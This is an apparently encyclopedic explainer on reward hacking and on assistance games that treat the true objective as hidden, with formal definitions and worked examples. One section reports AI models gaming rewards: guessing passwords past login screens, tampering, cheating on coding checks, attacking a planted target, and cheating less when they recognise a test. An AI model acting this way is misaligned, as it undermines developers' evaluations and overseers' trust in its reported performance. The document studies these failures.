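# Treating the true objective as hidden in order to reduce reward hacking, and the problems this leaves unsolved

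## Proxy rewards, reward hacking and acting on partial information

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system that learns by trial and error earns a high score without doing what the people who set the score wanted. It arises because a designer who wants a car to drive well, or an assistant to be useful, cannot fully express that goal as a formula and so scores something measurable that usually goes along with it. One proposed remedy is to build systems that treat the real goal as hidden, take the score as evidence about it, and act cautiously or ask a person when the evidence is insufficient. The argument over that remedy relies on two mathematical models of decision-making. An agent in a Markov decision process sees everything relevant to its choice, while a partially observable Markov decision process hides some of that information.

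### Rewards, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, here a program that chooses actions, learns from numerical rewards. Its usual setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s, a)$. The agent sees the current state in full, and nothing earlier matters for what happens next. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. The agent looks for a policy with a high expected return, which is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

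$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \cdots\big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight.

The standard example of reward hacking is a boat in a 2016 racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, 2022). Invented numbers show how circling can be the best policy. Suppose a power-up is worth 2 points, crossing the finishing line is worth 30, and $\gamma = 0.9$. A boat that circles and collects a power-up at every step has a return of $2/(1-0.9) = 20$. A boat that heads straight for the line and crosses it at step ten has a return of $30 \times 0.9^{10}$, or about 10.5. Circling therefore has the higher return, although the designers wanted the boat to race.

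The points in this game are a proxy reward, the measurable signal that the agent receives in place of the true objective. The true objective is what the people concerned want. Both can be written as reward functions, $R$ for the true objective and $\tilde{R}$ for the proxy. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true objective or fails to serve it.

The boat followed the rules of its game, but the points rewarded the wrong behavior. In other cases the reward is reasonable, but the agent finds a bug or an omission in its environment that lets it skip the task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats these as two overlapping categories, since the reward and the environment together define a task. A designer fixes the first kind of problem by changing the reward and the second by correcting the bug or omission.

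### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues asked which proxies could never lead an agent astray. Their definition compares two reward functions over a set of policies. The functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are hackable if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy and the true objective are unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. The proxy can still assign equal value to two policies that the true objective ranks differently.

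The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (1 point) above cleaning the other two rooms (0 points), while the owner values the clean attic at 1 point and the other two clean rooms at 2.

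The favourable result for the two-room proxy holds only if the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, without randomising. Suppose one randomised policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and the bedroom with probability 0.5, and never cleans the kitchen. Another cleans the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.5 each, and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, 1.1 to 1.0, but the owner prefers the second, 2.0 to 1.1.

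This is a small instance of the paper's main theorem. Over the set of all stationary policies (those that look only at the current state, and may randomise), two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant, meaning every policy earns the same return, or if the two rank all policies identically. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case. Neither case is much use to a designer, because a constant proxy gives the agent nothing to learn from, and a proxy that ranks policies identically to the true objective is equivalent to it.

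The reason lies in how returns add up. For each state and action, count how often a policy is expected to take that action in that state, with later visits discounted as before. Call these visit counts $F^\pi(s, a)$. The return is then a weighted sum of them:

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a)$$

Every policy is a point in a space whose coordinates are visit counts, and every reward function is a uniform slope across that space, represented by an arrow pointing uphill. When policies can randomise, the points fill a solid region, and a small step from anywhere inside it, in any direction within the region, leads to another policy. Suppose the arrow is $(1, 1)$ for the true objective and $(1, 0)$ for the proxy. The step $(1, -2)$ then raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true objective by 1. A step that raises the proxy and lowers the true objective exists for any two arrows unless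 they point the same way or one has zero length.

Considering only policies that already score well does not help, because the slope is the same everywhere. Skalse and colleagues proved the same result for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best score, and for the set of nearly deterministic policies.

A finite list of policies is different because there are gaps between the policies' visit counts. One can therefore rotate the reward direction until two policies tie, without reversing the order of any pair. Skalse and colleagues showed that, on such a list, every reward function has a non-constant unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a minor correction to this result by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. On a line, two non-constant reward functions can only rank the policies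 identically or in reverse. A larger difficulty for a designer is that the construction starts from the true objective, which the designer was unable to write down.

The theorem concerns hackability, which means that hacking is possible, and Skalse and colleagues say themselves that this is far from a guarantee that it will happen. Their definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which an optimiser is unlikely to find. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes will not solve climate change in the process. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly objects that knowing a pair of reward functions is hackable does not reveal whether the policy an agent ends up with does good or harm.

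### Hacking as a fall below ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how designers choose proxies in practice. A designer imagines ordinary behaviour and picks a signal that tracks the goal under that behaviour. The paper therefore fixes a base policy, such as typical human driving, and counts $\tilde{R}$ as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation with $R$ across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for the proxy does worse than the base policy by the true objective:

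$$J_R(\pi) < J_R(\pi_{\text{base}})$$

One test uses a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate a larger number of human drivers. The true objective is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed means shorter commutes. But autonomous cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

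The same thing happened in four other settings. In the first, the policy sets lockdown levels in a simulated pandemic, and in the second it gives insulin to simulated patients. The third trains a language model against a learned score of human preferences, using a larger scoring model as the true reward. The fourth is a toy world where a robot waters tomatoes. In all four, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but the true reward fell once training maximised the proxy alone.

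| Setting | True reward, base policy | True reward after optimising the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Tomato world | 5.86 | 2.35 |

Skalse and colleagues define hacking as a relation between reward functions, and their theorem gives a reason to distrust any imperfect proxy before training starts. Laidlaw and colleagues define it as an event, which a researcher can check for after training if the true reward is available for the test. Their definition also excludes cases that nobody would call hacking, such as maximising $-R$, which is disastrous but was never a plausible proxy for $R$. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls Laidlaw and colleagues' definition the less strict of the two.

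A drawback of this definition is that it depends on the base policy. An agent that beats a poor base policy does not count as hacking, even if it gives up most of what it could have achieved. But the definition also suggests a remedy for hacking, which is to keep the optimised policy close to the trusted base policy.

### Reward hacking in current models

Laboratories now use reinforcement learning to train language models to write code and operate computers, often with an automatic check as the reward. They have reported reward hacking in the resulting models.

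Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, describes some training tasks on a simulated desktop that opened at a login screen for which the model had no password. Guessing one, or otherwise getting round the login, helped earn the reward, so training encouraged it. Anthropic then built new tests with the same obstacle. All the production models it tested tried to guess credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious tampering in around 20% of runs. It also hacked about 15% of the time on another set of unfamiliar computer tasks. An audit flagged around half of the computer-use environments as encouraging hacks or leaving room for them, and Anthropic withdrew these from future training until it could improve them. Anthropic had missed the problem in earlier checks partly because it ran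 them with older models that were not capable enough to find the hacks.

The measured rate of reward hacking depends a good deal on whether one counts all attempts or only those that earn reward. In a large family of coding environments, Anthropic's automated judge found that Mythos 5.1 cheated and earned reward for it in about 0.06% of training episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. All the models attempted to cheat far more often, in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, and Mythos 5.1 did so least often.

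OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that used the hardest problems from a benchmark of security exercises. OpenAI planted a second target in the infrastructure running the test, one that a well-behaved model would leave alone. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI warns that the test covers two planted services in unusually difficult exercises and does not show that the model would respect every boundary elsewhere.

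Outside studies point to some of the causes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two sibling models on identical tasks and found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had additional reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more than DeepSeek-V3. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five frontier models and found that most hacked more on harder tasks, and that instructions to obey the rules reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

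The newest models seem to cheat less on some tests, though it is hard to say how much less. In a small benchmark described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, in about 30%. But in one environment, adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed. These are a few days' results, which peralice calls tentative. If they hold up, a low cheating rate in a test may partly reflect the model recognising that it is being tested. Rates also differ widely between developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a tracker by the safety firm Gray Swan found hacking in 0.8% of scenarios for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini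 3.8 Flash.

Most of these percentages aren't based on either formal definition, because nobody can compute $J_R$ for "help the user as the user would want". Instead, testers plant a recognisable shortcut or have a judge, often another language model, read the record and decide whether reward hacking occurred, which makes the judge a proxy too. In a September post on security incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance.

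### Partial observation and belief

In an MDP the agent sees the state. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops that assumption. It keeps the states, actions, transitions and rewards and adds observations: when action $a$ leads to state $s'$, the agent receives an observation $o$ with probability $O(o \mid s', a)$. The agent can condense everything it has seen so far into a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to each possible state. After each action and observation it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

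$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a) \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A policy then maps beliefs to actions, rather than states to actions as in an MDP.

Suppose the cleaning robot gives probability 0.3 to the kitchen floor being dirty. Its sensor reads "dirty" on 80% of dirty floors and on 10% of clean ones. The floor does not change while the robot looks at it, so the prediction step does not change the belief. If the sensor reads "dirty", the weight is $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$ for a dirty floor and $0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07$ for a clean one. The new belief that the floor is dirty is $0.24 / 0.31$, or about 0.77. A second, independent reading would raise this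 to 0.96 if it were "dirty" or lower it to 0.43 if it were "clean".

A robot's best action depends on what it believes. Suppose mopping a dirty floor earns a reward of 10, mopping a clean one earns −5, and leaving the floor alone earns 0. If the robot believes the floor is dirty with probability $b$, mopping has an expected reward of $15b - 5$, which is positive when $b$ exceeds one third. At $b = 0.3$, the robot should leave the floor alone. After one "dirty" reading, it should mop, for an expected reward of about 6.6. That reading has probability 0.31, and after a "clean" reading the robot would do nothing, so looking first raises its expected reward from 0 to about $0.31 \times 6.6$, or roughly 2 points. This gain in expected reward from learning something before acting is the value of information. If looking carried a penalty of 3 points, the robot would do better to skip it.

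The updated belief can be wrong if the probabilities used to compute it are wrong. If the sensor in fact reads "dirty" on half of all clean floors, the first reading justifies a belief of 0.41, and the robot's 0.77 is overconfident. Because the rule multiplies probabilities, a state that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the sensor reads.

In a textbook POMDP, the agent knows the reward function, but some fact about its surroundings is hidden, such as whether a floor is dirty. The same mathematics applies when the hidden fact is what the user wants.

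## The true objective as an unobserved part of the state

A designer who cannot specify the true objective can often write down a range of objectives that a person might have. The owner of the cleaning robot may care mostly about the kitchen, or about every room equally. A parameter $\theta$ identifies the owner's objective, and $R(s, a; \theta)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ under objective $\theta$. The robot then faces a POMDP in which it observes the house but not $\theta$.

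### From an MDP to a hidden objective

The construction starts from an ordinary MDP and replaces each state $s$ with a pair $(s, \theta)$. Actions change the first half of the pair as before and leave the second half alone:

$$T\big((s', \theta') \mid (s, \theta), a\big) = \begin{cases} T(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } \theta' = \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A prior belief $b_0$ gives each possible $\theta$ a probability before the agent has seen anything. The objectives with non-zero probability make up the hypothesis space $\Theta$. The agent looks for a policy with a high expected return, averaged over the possible objectives as well as over chance events in the world:

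$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b_0,\, \pi}\big[R(s_0, a_0; \theta) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1; \theta) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2; \theta) + \cdots\big]$$

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward after every action. Here $R(s, a; \theta)$ determines how well the agent has done, but the agent never sees its value. If it could, it would learn what the person wants by trial and error, and nobody would need a proxy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a variant in which the agent sees the true reward after each round, but $\theta$ may change between rounds. That variant suits cases where someone can measure the true reward afterwards, which the designer of the boat race could not do.

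### Human behaviour as an observation

With no evidence about $\theta$, the agent's belief would stay at the prior forever. The evidence comes from the person, who knows $\theta$ and acts on it. To use that evidence the agent needs a human model, which gives the probability of each human action for each possible objective. A common choice is

$$P(a^H \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a^H; \theta)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a'; \theta)\big)}$$

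Here $Q(s, a^H; \theta)$ is the return, measured by objective $\theta$, from taking action $a^H$ now and acting well afterwards. The formula makes better actions more likely without ruling out mistakes. The number $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) explain in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that a $\beta$ near zero describes someone who picks actions at random, and a very large $\beta$ describes someone who always picks one of the best.

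When the agent sees the person do $a^H$, it revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{P(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a^H \mid s, \theta')\, b(\theta')}$$

This is a much simpler case of the POMDP update. The state of the house is visible and $\theta$ does not change, so the agent has nothing to predict before it weighs the evidence.

Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that its owner cares about the kitchen or the bedroom. The owner picks up a mop and walks to the kitchen. Say that this action has a $Q$ of 2 if the kitchen matters and 0 if the bedroom does, and that walking to the bedroom has the reverse values. With $\beta = 1$, an owner who cares about the kitchen goes there with probability $e^2/(e^2 + 1)$, or 0.88, and an owner who cares about the bedroom does so with probability 0.12. The robot's probability that the owner cares about the kitchen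 therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.88. With $\beta = 0.25$ it rises only to 0.62, and with $\beta = 0$ it stays at 0.5, because the owner then chooses at random and the choice gives no evidence about which room matters.

The owner's walk may also change the house, since a person with a mop cleans floors. The robot then has to predict the person in order to predict the world. From its side, the probability of reaching state $s'$ is

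$$\sum_{a^H} P(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$$

where $a^R$ is the robot's own action. This probability depends on $\theta$, so a robot that believes the owner is about to do the kitchen can plan to start elsewhere.

### What becomes of the proxy reward

This model treats the proxy reward as evidence about the true objective, just as it treats the walk to the kitchen. A reading $o$ on some score has a probability $P(o \mid s, a, \theta)$ under each objective $\theta$, and the agent uses the reading to update its belief about $\theta$. The agent maximises $R(s, a; \theta)$ averaged over that belief. Since $o$ does not appear in $R$, a high reading can help the agent only by changing its belief about what the person wants.

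The racing boat could earn a return of 20 by circling or about 10.5 by heading for the finish line. Suppose it assigns probabilities to two possible objectives. Under the first, the designers want exactly what the points measure. Under the second, they want only a finished race, still worth 30, so circling is worth nothing. Heading for the line is worth about 10.5 under either objective, while the expected return from circling is 20 times the probability of the first. Circling is the better plan only if that probability is above 0.52.

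The boat's points go up while it circles, as both hypotheses predicted. Because the two likelihoods are equal, the agent's belief about the objective doesn't change, and circling looks no better than it did at the start, however many power-ups the boat collects. If a designer took the controls and steered for the finish line, the belief would change, because a designer who wanted points would be unlikely to do that.

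Some scores carry information. Suppose users approve of helpful answers 90% of the time and of unhelpful ones 30% of the time. If an assistant thinks its answer has a 50% chance of being helpful, it should raise that to 75% after seeing approval. If it pressed the approval button itself, approval would be equally likely whether or not the answer was helpful, so its estimate would stay at 50%. An assistant with this model therefore has no reason to press the button. This conclusion depends on the model including the possibility of tampering and assigning the right probabilities to it.

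### Four versions of the model

Researchers have built several models of this kind, which differ in what they assume the person can do. In the most limited role, the person only answers questions. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) considers a system that must make one decision for a user, such as a recommendation, and may ask questions first. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which assigns each outcome a number between 0 and 1. Questions don't change that function, but each one carries a penalty. The decision ends the process, and the reward for it is its expected utility. Planning the whole series of questions matters because several answers together may change the decision when no single answer would.

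A typical question in Boutilier's model is whether the user prefers some outcome to a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability $l$ and the worst otherwise. An accurate "yes" would mean that the outcome's utility is at least $l$. Boutilier allows for errors by giving each type of question a rate of false "yes" answers and a rate of false "no" answers. If the system starts with a uniform belief about the utility, sets $l$ to 0.5 and assumes that 10% of answers are wrong, a "yes" puts 90% of the probability on utilities above 0.5 and raises the outcome's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.7.

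In a hidden-goal MDP, which Fern and colleagues described in 2014, an agent tries to help a person who is already working on a task. The person's goal is the unobserved part of the state, and the agent treats the person's behaviour as a part of the environment to predict. *NOPA* (2023) uses such a model for home assistants. The helper observes the state of the world and the actions of the agent it is helping, and it infers a probability for each goal. Its expected reward is the probability that the current state satisfies the goal, minus a penalty for its action. If it estimates a 70% chance that a state satisfies the goal, its expected reward for reaching that state is 0.7 minus the penalty.

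*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) defines the supervision-POMDP, in which a person supervises a robot. The person orders an action, and the robot sees the order and then chooses from the same set of actions. Only the robot's choice affects the world. Hadfield-Menell measures obedience as the fraction of orders the robot carries out. Obeying every order is optimal if the person always orders the best action. If the person makes mistakes, a robot that infers the true objective $\theta$ from the orders can sometimes do better by choosing the action the person should have ordered.

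These three models all use a fixed model of the person, whose behaviour depends on $\theta$ but not on how the robot learns. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) drops that restriction. It starts from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward function from someone's behaviour, usually by assuming the behaviour is close to optimal. A robot that watches people in the morning could learn that they want coffee, but it should not want coffee for itself. Efficiently making a cup while the robot watches is also a poor way to teach it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are.

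Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game between a human and a robot. It begins with a starting state and an objective $\theta$ drawn from a prior that both players know. Only the human sees $\theta$. At each step, both players see the state, choose actions, observe each other's actions and receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The human can accept a lower reward now to give the robot better information, if the robot's later actions make up for the loss. The shared reward already gives the human an incentive to teach and the robot an incentive to learn. Later work usually calls this kind of model an assistance game.

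| Model | What the person can do | How the model treats the person |
|---|---|---|
| Preference elicitation | Answer questions | Fixed answer probabilities |
| Hidden-goal MDP | Pursue a goal in a world shared with the agent | Part of the environment |
| Supervision-POMDP | Give orders, which only the robot can carry out | Fixed human model |
| CIRL | Act in a shared world, and teach | A second decision-maker |

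The designer can also treat the person's biases as unobserved, along with the objective. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), an assistant gives advice that the person is free to ignore, and learns about the person's reward function and biases from how the person responds. This relaxes the assumption that the designer knows how the person makes mistakes, but the designer still has to supply the range of possible biases.

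### Why not learn the reward first?

In a simpler design, one part of the system learns a reward function from human data, and another part then maximises it. Rohin Shah and colleagues compared this design with assistance games in 2020. Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, explained the comparison on the podcast TalkRL with the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office. The robot does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies have the same crust, so a good plan is to make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her which filling she wants and then finish the pie.

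The two-part system cannot form that plan because the part that acts cannot ask questions or count on learning more later. It has to bake using only what the learning part has already found out, and if the three fillings are equally likely, it will choose the wrong one two times in three. An agent in an assistance game chooses from one set of actions that includes both making the crust and asking questions. It can predict that it will know more once Alice is home, so it can wait until then to choose the filling.

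Separating learning from planning also affects which questions the system asks. A component whose only job is to learn $\theta$ has reason to ask about anything that $\theta$ covers. Shah's example is a household robot that asks where its owner would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. An agent that learns and plans together can predict that the answer is unlikely to affect its actions, and can postpone the question until Martians seem likely to arrive. It can also help Alice with the first pie she bakes, by fetching the mixing bowl when she starts collecting ingredients, whereas a two-part system would watch her bake the whole pie and help with the next one.

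Keeping track of uncertainty does not by itself remove the difference. The learning part can pass on a full probability distribution over objectives, as inverse reinforcement learning can. But if no more evidence is coming, the best the acting part can do is maximise the average reward function under that distribution. That average is one fixed function, and it can differ from the true objective like any other proxy. Alternating between ten steps of learning and ten of acting doesn't help much either, because neither part plans around what the other will do. Shah said he and his coauthors included this arrangement in the paper because people kept suggesting it.

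The two designs coincide in one case, when all the communication happens in a first phase and the person does nothing else in that phase. An assistance game then reduces to learning a reward and optimising it. Shah also distinguishes how developers train a system from how the trained system behaves. Developers could use human feedback to produce an assistant that behaves like either design, so the presence of a reward model in training does not show which kind they have built.

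The drawback of the integrated design is that optimal planning is computationally intractable for realistic problems. An optimal agent has to keep a probability for every objective in its hypothesis space and plan for every way its belief might change. Shah's comparison concerns ideal agents that can do this.

### How hard is the game to solve?

CIRL seems to make the computation harder still, because its two players know different things. The general model for such problems is the decentralised POMDP, in which each player may have private observations. Each player then has to consider everything the other might have seen and what the other might conclude about the player's own observations. General algorithms for these problems take time that grows doubly exponentially.

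Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that CIRL avoids most of this. Their Theorem 1 states that for any CIRL game with state space $\mathcal{S}$ and objectives $\Theta$, there is a POMDP with a single decision-maker whose hidden state space $\mathcal{S}_C$ has size

$$|\mathcal{S}_C| = |\mathcal{S}| \cdot |\Theta|$$

and which can match the return of any pair of policies in the game. To see why, imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not $\theta$. At every step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a list that names an action for each possible $\theta$. The human looks up the true $\theta$ on the list and does what it says. The robot knows the list, so the human's action is evidence about $\theta$. The coordinator has to keep track of only the state and $\theta$, because the human's knowledge of $\theta$ is the only private information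 in the game.

A house with three rooms, each clean or dirty, has eight visible states. With ten possible objectives, the coordinator's problem has 80 hidden states, however long the game has lasted. But at each step the coordinator must choose a list giving the human's action under each objective, and if the human has three actions, there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, such lists. There may also be far more than ten objectives. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an environment with about $10^{400}$ possible objectives, too many to store a probability for each.

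A corollary of the theorem is that some optimal pair of policies has the robot act only on the current state and its belief about $\theta$, and the human act only on those two and $\theta$ itself. The robot doesn't need to remember how it arrived at its belief. The human's policy depends on that belief because what the human should teach depends on what the robot already knows. *AssistanceZero* cites the 2016 paper for an optimal human policy that depends only on the state and $\theta$, but the corollary is weaker, because it lets the human's policy depend on the robot's belief as well.

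The theorem relies on both players seeing the whole state. If the human and the robot each see only part of it, they have private information beyond $\theta$, and *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) notes that the problem is then equivalent to a two-player decentralised POMDP. An optimal pair of policies is also the best the players could do if they agreed on a plan before the human learned $\theta$, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan. The theorem therefore gives an upper limit on how well a human and a robot can do together, and real pairs may fall well short of it.

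### Paperclips and staples

The same paper works through a game small enough to solve by hand. A human and a robot make office supplies. The parameter $\theta$, between 0 and 1, is the value of a paperclip to the human, and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$. A batch of $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples, written $(p, q)$, is therefore worth

$$R = \theta p + (1 - \theta) q$$

The human moves first and makes two items, choosing $(0,2)$, $(1,1)$ or $(2,0)$. The robot watches and then makes $(0,90)$, $(50,50)$ or $(90,0)$. It starts with a uniform prior over $\theta$.

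Suppose first that the human follows a simple rule that the robot knows. The human chooses two staples when $\theta$ is below one third, one of each item when it is between one third and two thirds, and two paperclips when it is above two thirds. If the human chooses two staples, the robot's belief becomes uniform between 0 and one third, with a mean of one sixth. The reward is linear in $\theta$, so the robot can compare its options using the mean. Ninety staples are worth $90 \times 5/6 = 75$ in expectation, ninety paperclips are worth 15, and the mixed batch is worth 50 whatever $\theta$ is, so the robot makes staples. If the human instead chooses one of each, the mean is one half and ninety of either item are worth 45 in expectation, so the robot makes the mixed batch.

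Nothing makes the human follow that rule, however. A human who considers only these two items gets $2(1 - \theta)$ from two staples, $2\theta$ from two paperclips and 1 from one of each. Such a human chooses the mixed pair only when $\theta$ is exactly one half, where all three options tie. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes this kind of human, called an "expert demonstrator". A robot that expects an expert responds to two staples with ninety staples, to two paperclips with ninety paperclips, and to one of each with the mixed batch.

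Now suppose the human knows how the robot will respond. Each choice determines the output of both players, so the human should compare the totals:

| Human's choice | Robot's response | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,2)$ | $(0,90)$ | $92(1 - \theta)$ |
| $(1,1)$ | $(50,50)$ | $51$ |
| $(2,0)$ | $(90,0)$ | $92\theta$ |

The mixed pair beats two staples when $51 > 92(1 - \theta)$, that is, when $\theta$ is above 41/92, and it beats two paperclips when $\theta$ is below 51/92. So the human should make one of each when $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly between 0.446 and 0.554. At $\theta = 0.49$, making one of each gives the human 0.02 less reward on the first move than making two staples, but the robot then makes a batch worth 50 instead of 45.9.

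The robot has no reason to change its responses once the human starts to teach. After $(1,1)$ its belief is uniform over the middle range, whose mean is still one half, and after $(0,2)$ the mean is about 0.22, so staples remain the best choice. The two policies are therefore best responses to each other. Theorem 3 of the paper is the general result that in some games, a human who responds optimally to a robot that expects expert demonstrations will not give expert demonstrations.

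The gain from teaching is small in this example. If $\theta$ is uniform, the average total rises from 69 to about 69.3, because only 11% of the possible values lie in the middle range and the improvement there is at most 5 points. The theorem shows that expert behaviour can be suboptimal but does not quantify the loss.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a larger effect in a simulation where a human steered a robot across a grid. The robot inferred a reward function from the path, then had to collect reward alone from a random starting square. In their illustrated example, two areas of the grid had high reward. The expert went directly to the better one and stayed, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The teacher visited both areas. Over 500 randomly drawn objectives, robots that learned from the teacher fell short of a robot that knew the true objective by significantly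 less than robots that learned from the expert did. The teacher was an algorithm with access to the robot's learning method, so the experiment shows how much teaching could help, but not whether ordinary users would teach this well.

The simulation also varied how reliable the robot assumed the human to be, which $\beta$ represents in the human model. The teacher did best when the robot assumed a moderate amount of noise. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If the robot expects perfection, the teacher has no way to show it which of the many objectives that share the same optimal path is correct.

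### When the robot expects a teacher

If people act to teach a robot, the robot should take this into account when interpreting their actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example in which the person cannot correct a robot that ignores this. A human and a robot are building a shape from four blocks, two of which already stand in a tower. The human places the third block and the robot places the fourth. One possible target is an L, which needs one block on top and one at the side, in either order. The other requires the third block to go at the side.

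Suppose the robot assumes that the human acts as if alone and never makes a mistake. A human who wants the L would then place the side block half the time, and a human who wants the other shape would always do so. If $b$ is the robot's prior belief in the other shape, a side block raises it to

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - b)} = \frac{2b}{1 + b}$$

With $b = 0.3$ this is 0.46, which is below one half, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes an L. If the human had built upward instead, the robot would have added the side block and also completed an L. Whenever $b$ starts below one third, a human who wants the other shape will get an L whatever they do. It would not help to assume a more rational human, because this calculation already assumes a perfectly rational one.

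A human who wants the L and anticipates the robot's reasoning would instead build upward, which leaves no doubt about the target. Placing the block to the side then signals the other shape, so a robot that expects this behavior can identify either target from one move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in a class of games where actions can distinguish the goals in this way, a single round of such reasoning produces an optimal pair of strategies. Computing this pair does not require solving the full POMDP.

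A robot that expects to be taught may misread a person who is not trying to teach. Someone who wants the L and happens to place the side block first would now get the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier work raised this concern, and they reply that a robot that expects teaching still responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome. That is true in the block game, where the person who wanted the L could get it next time by building upward. To do so, however, the person has to know what the robot takes each move to mean. Hadfield-Menell studied a different setting, in which the person is still learning which option is best and uses actions purely as a code to tell the robot what they have found. Such codes can achieve optimal learning, but the results can be arbitrarily bad when the robot decodes the actions differently from how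 the person encoded them.

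## When uncertainty about the objective changes behaviour

If an agent maximises expected reward and will learn nothing more about $\theta$, it behaves as though it were certain that the true reward function is the average of all those it considers possible. Being unsure what people want is therefore not enough to make an agent cautious.

### The mean reward function

The proof again writes the return as a sum of rewards weighted by the visit counts $F^\pi(s,a)$. The agent averages this sum over its belief $b$, and swapping the order of the two sums gives

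$$J(\pi) = \sum_\theta b(\theta) \sum_{s,a} R(s,a;\theta)\, F^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} \Big[\sum_\theta b(\theta)\, R(s,a;\theta)\Big] F^\pi(s,a)$$

The bracket is the mean reward function $\bar{R}(s,a)$, so every policy has the same expected return under the belief as under $\bar{R}$, and the same policy is best for both. The swap works because the visit counts do not depend on $\theta$. The world responds to actions in the same way under every objective, and the agent receives no evidence that would make its actions depend on the objective.

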